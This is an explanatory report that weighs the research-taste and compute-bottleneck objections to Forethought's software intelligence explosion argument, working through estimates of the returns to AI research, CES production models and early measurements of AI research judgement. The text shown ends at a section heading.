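# The research-taste objection to Forethought's software intelligence explosion argument

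## The argument that automated AI research would accelerate itself

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Better software increases the number or ability of the AI systems doing research, so they find the next improvements sooner, and the cycle repeats. The wider idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine smarter than people could also design better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made quantitative estimates for the software version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that once AI can do all AI research, software progress alone could plausibly keep speeding up, and might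 produce far more advanced systems within months.

Critics mostly accept that automation would speed up AI research, but dispute by how much. Some doubt that AI will have enough research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting the results. Others argue that the computing power needed for experiments would limit the acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI as writing that a software-driven acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". A third objection is that large numbers of researchers working at once get in each other's way. All three objections concern the strength of the feedback loop, so this section describes the loop first.

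### Full automation on a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson call the triggering technology ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". ASARA can do every task in AI research and development, so it could do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They use "software" to mean everything that improves AI other than more hardware, including neural network architecture, training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, prompting, and the "scaffolding" of tools and code around a finished model.

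Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed partly to isolate the software feedback loop. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion had usually argued that AI could not design and build better chips fast enough, but that objection does not apply to a loop that runs on existing chips. A developer can use better software almost at once, whereas new chips have to be manufactured first. They also have a policy reason, since most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking and regulating hardware. Nobody expects chip production to stop when ASARA arrives, and they treat the assumption as conservative.

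Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company could use its training chips to run a very large number of copies at once. Eth and Davidson put this number at hundreds of thousands in 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. But they warn that the first ASARA might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

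"Full automation" could therefore mean anything from replacing each researcher with one slightly better machine to replacing each with a million much better ones. In Forethought's August 2025 follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden define ASARA as replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900. They place it near the "superhuman coder" of the *AI 2027* forecast, a system that matches the best humans at coding but lags behind them on research taste.

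### A toy model

Whether the first jump in speed leads to further acceleration is a separate question, which Eth and Davidson explain with a deliberately crude model. In the model, progress consists of papers, and each AI writes one a month. All AIs are equally good, and research can improve only efficiency. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AIs. The model starts with one AI, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers.

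Later doublings take more papers, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Whether progress accelerates depends on how many more. The table compares a case where each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before with a case where it needs one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, 1.5 times each time | Months taken |
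|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

Ideas get harder to find in both worlds. When the papers triple, the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes half as long again as the last and progress fizzles. When the papers grow by half, the workforce outruns the difficulty and each doubling takes three quarters of the time. Those times form a geometric series, and the whole infinite series has a finite sum:

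$$2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - 0.75} = 8 \text{ months}$$

In the model, efficiency becomes infinite eight months after full automation, though nobody takes this literally. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would be complete after about seven and a half months, but by the twentieth the AIs would have to double their own efficiency in about six hours. This matters because, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Generation time is Ord's term for the time it takes to get from an improved system to the next system it helps to build. If that time has a minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential for a while, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

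Training is the most obvious step that could set a minimum time, since the largest runs last months. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, a company could cut training time by a factor of three and use the remaining factor of ten to build a more powerful system. They expect retraining to delay an explosion more than prevent one, though they call the question open. The eight-month figure is best read as an illustration of compounding, not a forecast.

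### The returns to software research

Eth and Davidson compress the contest between a growing workforce and harder ideas into one number, the returns to software R&D, written *r*. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, if each doubling of efficiency needs *k* times as many papers as the last, the cumulative pile of papers also ends up growing by a factor of *k* per doubling. One doubling of the pile then corresponds to

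$$r = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln k}$$

doublings of efficiency. With *k* = 3 this gives *r* ≈ 0.63, and with *k* = 1.5 it gives *r* ≈ 1.7. (The match is exact only after the first few doublings, while the early papers still weigh in the total.)

The dividing line is *k* = 2, where *r* = 1. Each doubling then takes twice as much work as the last, but twice the workforce is available to do it, so every doubling takes two months. The doublings get faster if *r* is above 1, because each doubling of effort then produces more than one doubling of the workforce, and slower if *r* is below 1.

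Software can still improve quickly when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that ASARA shortens the first doubling of software to one month. If *r* is 0.7, the next doublings take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves roughly thirtyfold in under a year, which they compare to the recent yearly pace of AI progress from all sources, including hardware. If *r* is 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. In either case *r* must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do.

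Outside the toy model, better software also makes AI smarter, so "twice as good" needs a definition. Eth and Davidson count a capability gain as a doubling if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. Much of what follows depends on this convention, which lets one number cover both kinds of progress but requires a conversion rate between them that nobody has measured well.

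### What Eth and Davidson had to go on

Researchers can estimate *r* before ASARA exists, because human research has the same structure, by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. The best data came from computer vision. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Using the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort, it estimated *r* at 1.4. The 5th-to-95th percentile range ran from 0.8 to 2.4, so this estimate did not rule out a fizzle.

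Epoch's central figures for neighbouring fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson added a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. Median efficiency had grown by 28% a year and the number of US programmers and computer science graduates by about 7%, which gives a ratio of 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

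They then raised the estimate to account for two things that training efficiency leaves out. Gains from improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, multiply with gains from better training algorithms and might up to double *r*. Capability gains might plausibly double it again. With these adjustments, they guessed that *r* is between 1 and 4.

All of this evidence comes from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, whereas an explosion on fixed hardware would not have that help. Eth and Davidson saw two ways this difference could matter. Researchers could no longer run more and larger experiments just by waiting for new chips. They would also lose a source of easy discoveries, because each increase in computing power had let them try algorithms that were previously impossible to test. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered the guess to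 between 0.5 and 2.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Davidson and Houlden redid this reasoning in August 2025 with a figure for every adjustment. They began with the 1.4 from computer vision.

Better training efficiency lets a company train a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of parallel copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden used 2, which raised *r* from 1.4 to 2.8. They then multiplied by 1.45 to account for improvements after pre-training, which raised *r* to 4, though they had little direct evidence for that factor.

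Forethought then lowers *r* to account for two limits. The first is that experiment compute would stop growing, which reduces *r* to 3. The reduction is small because Forethought thinks that the most informative experiments are those close to the size of a frontier training run, and that the number of those a company can afford has not been rising anyway. The second limit, the fixed scale of the hardware, reduces *r* further. OpenAI had measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of capability, which leaves out gains that appear only at new scales, and found a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch's nine. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives about 1.7.

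The last deduction accounts for software progress before 2030. Davidson and Houlden guess that software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reaches its limits, and they assume *r* falls linearly to zero over that distance, or by 0.17 for each order of magnitude. They allow for three orders of magnitude of ordinary progress by 2030, which lowers *r* by 0.5 to 1.2. They then spread their uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of the median, and give *r* about a 60% chance of starting above 1. That probability follows directly from their choice of median and range.

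The conclusion is sensitive to the first step. If a doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of copies, as in the machine-learning experiments to which Davidson and Houlden gave more weight, the same calculation gives an *r* of 1.02. They also offer a check that ignores capability gains and counts only reductions in the compute needed to run a model. It gives a range of 1 to 2, which they take as a sign that *r* is fairly likely to exceed 1. But the check omits the three deductions they apply in the main estimate, which would lower the range to roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Their case for acceleration on fixed chips therefore needs capability gains to be worth much more than extra copies. They may well be, since a smarter researcher can do things that several ordinary ones cannot, but this part of the argument has the least evidence behind it.

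### Later estimates

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced new estimates later in 2025 from publication records in three fields. Because they had only an average rate of software progress for each field, they used the kind of Bayesian method that *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) recommends for limited data. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, though that field is the closest to the systems in question.

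Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, turned those figures into a timetable in September 2026. Eth and Davidson are among the paper's many authors, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Their model is the standard one from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of software and *E* is research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much output rises when more researchers work at once. After full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of software is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. This growth rate rises only if λ exceeds β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

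Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They start from the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, provided that *r* stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

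The starting rate is cautious because it leaves out any immediate speedup from deploying ASARA, but the value of λ is not cautious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of discovery, whereas economists normally assume λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. λ matters even when *r* stays the same, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while *r* is their ratio. With λ at 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, and *r* unchanged at about 1.4, the same calculation gives a tenfold pace after roughly three years.

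A more recent estimate is very close to the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) studies the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. He estimates that this efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and research staff by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. His model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and both conditions hold in 49% of his simulated draws. He warns against reading that share as a probability, and his model leaves out experiment compute.

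### Why the historical figures may be too high

Staff, chips and software all grew together over the years these estimates cover. Dividing software progress by the growth in researchers therefore attributes to researchers the progress that extra chips made possible. Chan and colleagues accept that this biases *r* upward for a world in which compute stays fixed. Their example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute.

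The share of progress that depends on scale could be very large. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. If only the factor of 2.6 is counted, efficiency grew by 0.09 log points a year, and dividing that rate by Tadepalli's figure for research staff would put *r* near 0.1.

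That is surely too low for a software intelligence explosion, which would start on today's enormous stock of chips, where another invention like the transformer would have its full effect. Fixed hardware would prevent research from continuing to move to new scales, and might also prevent it from producing such inventions at all. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

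Some errors instead make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out progress made after pre-training, and counting authors or papers in one field misses work that spills over from neighbouring fields, which can bias the result in either direction. Chan and colleagues also assume that research labour grows in proportion to capability. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, a gain in capability adds more to research than they assume, and *r* is higher than the historical figures suggest.

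## Research taste as the scarce input

An AI company can think of far more experiments than it can run. Its progress depends on how many it runs and how much it learns from each, and research taste determines how much it learns. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a year and one in twenty leads to an improvement, so it finds five improvements. If better judgement raises that rate to one in ten, it finds ten, the same gain it would get from doubling the chips it uses for experiments.

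In *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide software research into experiment selection (thinking up ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results) and experiment implementation (writing the code and running it). They expect AI to automate implementation first, because coding data is plentiful and code is easier to check. After that, faster coding helps less and less, since the experiments still have to wait for chips. The forecast's successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), therefore treats better taste as the main driver of any software intelligence explosion.

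Doubts about taste take three forms. AI might never acquire it, so people would still choose the experiments. Automated researchers might have only ordinary taste, and no number of ordinary researchers may match an excellent one. Or taste might come from experience that takes a lot of time and resources to gain, so it could not improve quickly inside the feedback loop.

### If people keep choosing the experiments

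In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe taste as a remaining human advantage "for now". Taste, in their account, includes choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. They allow that more data and computing power might never produce a great researcher's judgement, though they think progress is unlikely to stall in this way.

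*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports similar doubts among researchers. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas at all. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of why people hold this view than of how many do.

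If the doubters are right, ASARA will not arrive, because ASARA by definition can do every research task. This challenges the premise of Eth and Davidson's argument but leaves open what ASARA would do if it existed. Tasks that AI cannot do would also limit the gains from partial automation. If a tenth of research work had to be done by people and nothing could replace it, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly and the staff spent all their time on that tenth.

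Anthropic answers that progress would compound even if its model, Claude, never developed good taste. Most advances are incremental, and if setting directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work, each person can steer much more of it than before. This is a good reason to expect a large speed-up, but a human share fixed at 5% would limit it to 20 times, so progress can keep accelerating only if that share keeps shrinking.

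Tadepalli works out how fast it has to shrink. In his model AI can do a share *a* of research tasks, and people do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed that of the human staff alone by more than a factor of

$$(1-a)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If σ is zero, extra work elsewhere can't make up for the shortage, and a human share of one tenth gives the tenfold ceiling. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the same share gives a ceiling of about 370-fold. How much a human monopoly on taste would limit research therefore depends heavily on whether running many experiments well can make up for mediocre choices about which ones to run.

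The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. An explosion in this model requires two conditions:

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the returns to parallel effort. The new terms are η, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do, and μ, the rate at which the human share shrinks, both relative to the level of technology. In words, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling set by human tasks.

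Tadepalli estimates the ratio for human tasks at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. People could therefore keep some of the work throughout an explosion, as long as their share fell fast enough. But if taste were a fixed set of tasks that AI never took over, the ceiling would stop rising and the explosion would end.

Tadepalli's data cannot rule that out. He ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, using 96 tasks from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and assumes that an AI able to do tasks of one length can do all shorter ones. Under that assumption, each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But an AI that completes week-long coding projects might still fail to choose well between two research directions, even if the choice takes an experienced scientist only an afternoon. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model also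 leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, because it counts better-than-human taste only as an efficiency gain.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek examined automation bottlenecks in both software and hardware research in their 2026 working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. Chan and colleagues report its finding that fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an explosion even when some tasks resist automation. Because hardware improves in that model, the result only indirectly supports an explosion on fixed chips. Chan and colleagues add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

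### What a better researcher is worth

The doubt about copies is partly an objection to how economists model research. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The AI Futures Project likewise calls the number of parallel workers "a much less natural unit than research taste quality".

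Forethought's definition of ASARA avoids some of the difficulty because it gives every human researcher, including the company's best scientist, 30 equals. But Kokotajlo and Lifland project that the superhuman coder, ASARA's nearest counterpart in *AI 2027*, will have the taste of someone at the 25th percentile of a leading company's researchers. A workforce like that would lack the company's best judgement, so its 900-fold advantage in labour would be worth less than it appears.

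The main reply is that Forethought's measure of software progress already includes better taste, converted into an equivalent number of copies. On this accounting, if extra copies are a poor substitute for judgement, the first ASARA adds less to research than the number of copies suggests, but every later improvement in its judgement adds more. Ordinary taste would therefore slow the start, but would stop the acceleration only if taste also failed to improve.

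Estimates of how much judgement adds are guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that a superhuman coder would make software progress five times as fast. They tried three methods of estimating the speedup from a superhuman researcher, which would also match the best scientists' taste.

| Method used by Kokotajlo and Lifland | Speed-up from a superhuman researcher | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply separate sources of gain | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
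| Build up from surveys on narrower questions | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Adjust researchers' direct estimates | 24 | 5 to 112 |

Forethought lists the figure of 417 among its evidence for a large initial speed-up. But Kokotajlo and Lifland, who produced it, write that it "feels too high", and they forecast 25. They reached 417 by multiplying the coder's speed-up by seven further guesses. Two of these concern taste: a factor of 2 to 8 from having many more AIs think about each choice, and a factor of 1.5 to 5 from each AI judging better. Because the guesses are multiplied, a slight overestimate in each would make the product much too high.

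The second method attributes less to ability. It starts with a factor of 7 for staff who work 30 times as fast and a factor of 3 for 30 times as many staff. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5, and the lack of diversity among copies cancels part of the gain.

The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best employee and one where everyone was as good as the median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast with the all-best staff, with experiment selection responsible for a factor of 3.25. Since real companies already employ a mixture, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that moving from today's staff to an all-best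 staff would give half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 2.5.

The answers are reasonable evidence that people inside these companies see large differences in judgement between colleagues. They are too weak to support a particular multiplier, because they come from eight acquaintances describing companies that none of them had seen. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that their second and third methods agreed so closely, but the two methods are only partly independent because both include the same factor of 2.5.

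### The returns estimate without gains in ability

Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 for *r* depends on similar judgements. One step doubles *r* to allow for gains in capability, which include better taste. Leaving out the doubling and keeping the other steps gives

$$1.4 \times 1.45 \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{9}{16} \times 0.7 \approx 0.6$$

This figure is a recalculation that Forethought did not publish. The factors after 1.4 represent improvements after pre-training, the end of growth in experiment compute, the fixed scale of hardware and the progress expected before 2030. With *r* at 0.6 and Forethought's other median assumptions, each doubling of software would take about 15% longer than the last, and the initial burst of speed would fade. The 0.6 also matches the top of the range from Forethought's efficiency-only check after the same deductions.

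The recalculation goes further than the objection about taste, because it removes all the extra value of a more capable model, including better coding and planning. A milder version removes only the part that comes from taste. Forethought assumes that a doubling of training efficiency is worth 2 doublings of copies. One is the efficiency gain itself, and the other is the extra value of capability. For *r* to reach 1, the total must be about 1.67 doublings, so the central estimate would fall below that threshold if taste supplied more than a third of the extra value and then stopped improving.

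### Whether taste can improve inside the loop

Coding agents improve quickly in part because a computer can test their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that research is harder to evaluate because it is difficult to establish whether a piece of work contributes to its field. They write that the lack of reliable answers to train on could be a "huge conceptual blocker". They give a 30% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher needs new science and not just more engineering. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

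Published research on self-improving AI is consistent with this worry. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that training on a model's own output works where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, and degrades elsewhere. They split the difficulty of setting research directions into two problems, verifying whether an idea is good and choosing which ideas to evaluate, and better verification solves only the first. Two interviewees in Field and colleagues' study did see verification as the bottleneck, arguing that AI can already generate ideas in bulk and the hard part is discarding the bad ones.

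A company could plausibly train a model for verification by hiding the outcomes of past experiments, asking the model to predict them and rewarding it for accuracy. The model could practise on tens of thousands of experiments, which no human has done. Much of the data already exists, so the training need not wait for new results. But people chose which past experiments to run, so a model trained on them learns less about the ideas nobody tried. Its judgement may also go out of date as research moves to new kinds of system.

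Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the delay to be short. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already have top-level research taste. If it doesn't, they think human researchers would typically need four years to close the gap without AI help. With AI speeding up the work, their median estimate is about four months. That estimate is no more reliable than the four-year figure and the assumed speed-up, which are both judgements.

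*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a forum comment, makes the more ambitious claim that better judgement alone could drive an intelligence explosion. The commenter suggests that the very best researchers may have ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, although their brains, genes and experience are almost the same. If such small differences have such large effects, a far larger human population would presumably include people with much better taste than today's best researchers, and AI systems could differ from human brains by much more than people differ from one another. Taste would then be far from any limit. If each doubling of taste also made the next one quicker, the result would be a "Tastularity". In the extreme case, an AI could work out its next design from experiments that people had already run.

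This argument is about how much room there is for improvement, but an explosion depends on how fast AI can make those improvements. Even the evidence that there is room is uncertain, because tenfold differences in scientists' results need not come from tenfold differences in taste. A scientist's record also reflects luck, colleagues and access to chips, and early success brings more of all of these.

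The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how quickly improving taste would speed up AI research. Its model combines the gap between top and median researchers, the rate at which AI taste improves as training becomes more effective, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In the median case, taste alone does not produce an explosion because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before, though the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the earlier *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves, which the project based on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other skills. If taste is harder to train than those skills, even the new estimate is too high. The full model also includes growing compute and better coding, which can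 speed up progress when taste alone would not.

### Tests of AI research judgement

Direct measurements of AI judgement are recent, and the most detailed come from Anthropic. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, plus or minus about eight percentage points of sampling error.

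The 64% figure overstates how well the model would do in general, because the test used moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both figures hold, researchers would have to go wrong about two thirds of the time for a model to win half of all comparisons. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than the 64% itself, though it concerns steps within an investigation and not the choice of what to investigate.

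Anthropic has also let Claude-based agents run a whole project, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a checkable target, which research directions usually lack. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

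A 2025 study by Wen and colleagues comes closer to testing the choice of ideas. Chan and colleagues cite it in noting that AI systems can in some situations predict which research ideas will succeed more accurately than human experts can. This is direct evidence against the view that AI cannot learn to evaluate ideas, but ranking ideas is easier than finding good ones.

The amount of work people hand over to AI is changing fastest. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. Tadepalli reports that Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic measured automation there by sorting the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it takes and rating how far AI had automated it. A person who supervises at a high level can still choose the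 goals, so this share could keep rising without any improvement in AI's research taste. Anthropic has not published the categories or their individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check how much of the automated work calls for judgement.

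## Experiments limited by a fixed stock of computing power

Even an AI with excellent research taste has to test its ideas. Researchers rarely know whether a new training method works until they have trained something with it, and a fixed stock of chips limits how much they can train. Careful planning gets more out of the chips for a while, but once AI plans experiments as well as anyone could, adding researchers does little to speed up progress. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows. Davidson set out roughly this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an April 2025 research note, and called it the best objection to his own view.

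He was responding to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which made the objection in economic terms. Epoch noted that, among the software fields it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but leaves open how far extra thinking could replace them. Epoch knew of no good estimate of this for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate for US manufacturing, an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7. At that value, Epoch argued, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

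### A ceiling on the speed of research

Davidson reconstructed the argument with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is cognitive labour, each set to 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is related to the elasticity σ by σ = 1/(1−ρ), so the manufacturing figure of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

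Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero, and the pace of progress approaches

$$Y_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{1/|\rho|}$$

If ρ is zero, the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{KL}$, which has no ceiling. The table applies the formula, without the parallel penalty, to the 900-fold increase in labour that Forethought uses to define ASARA.

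| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

In their March 2025 report, Eth and Davidson in effect assumed that ρ was zero. Davidson acknowledged this a month later and said zero was probably a bit too high.

A negative ρ also weakens the feedback loop well before progress reaches the ceiling. A 1% increase in labour always raises the pace of progress by about 0.5% when ρ is zero, but by only 0.2% when ρ is −0.2 and labour has already grown 900-fold. The returns to software research, *r*, fall in the same proportion. If Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 is right for a ρ of zero, then *r* would be about 0.5 with a ρ of −0.2 from the moment ASARA started work. Even with a ρ of −0.05, *r* would only just reach 1. This calculation is original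 to this report and assumes that better software adds labour without adding experiments, which Davidson disputes.

### Why Davidson expects a high ceiling

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2 to about 100. Those estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. It is hard to infer the ceiling from a twofold change. Under the formula, doubling labour raises output by 41% if ρ is zero, which implies no ceiling, and by 38% if ρ is −0.4, which keeps progress below six times its original speed. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, which could be too high or too low.

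Davidson argues that ρ is higher in AI research, noting that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that businesses with too little equipment cannot use extra workers well at first, but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make that adjustment in days or weeks. They might if they could work out the new methods by thinking, but testing any of those methods would use the same limited supply of chips.

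Economists' data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson expects intelligence to help more than numbers, and cites the survey in which eight AI researchers estimated large gains from having only top staff. In the formula, though, a smarter workforce only counts as a larger *L*, which doesn't raise the ceiling. Better researchers would raise it only if they learned more from each unit of compute, for instance by spotting a failing run early or finding a small test that settles a major question. That seems likely to some extent, but the survey did not measure it.

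Davidson then asks how fast progress could be if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today. After considering what they could do and talking to people in the field, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible". The superintelligent researchers could shrink experiments and optimise every part of the software, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. His conclusion depends largely on this judgement, since a ρ of −0.2 implies a ceiling of about 30. He accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low instead.

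His last argument is that only one route to better AI has to avoid the compute limit. Small experiments might turn out to predict large ones, or AI might improve a great deal through better scaffolding or data. But a route that needs little compute must also be able to produce most of the progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a counterexample in which a system depends on two algorithms and its total compute is the sum of what each uses. If AI improves only one of them, progress speeds up for a while, then stalls as the other accounts for nearly all the compute. Some routes also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already runs a chip at half its possible efficiency can improve only twofold.

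Davidson concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gave a 10–40% chance that, despite compute limits, software would at some point improve by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year on fixed hardware. Five orders of magnitude is about 17 doublings, which would take about six years at the recent pace of one every four and a half months. Epoch's ceiling of 5.7 is just too low to fit them into a year, while a ceiling of 32 is high enough if diminishing returns are mild. Davidson also expected compute limits to make little difference in the early stages. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where lowering ρ from 0 to −0.2 cuts the first jump from 30 to 10.

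### What AI companies' spending suggests

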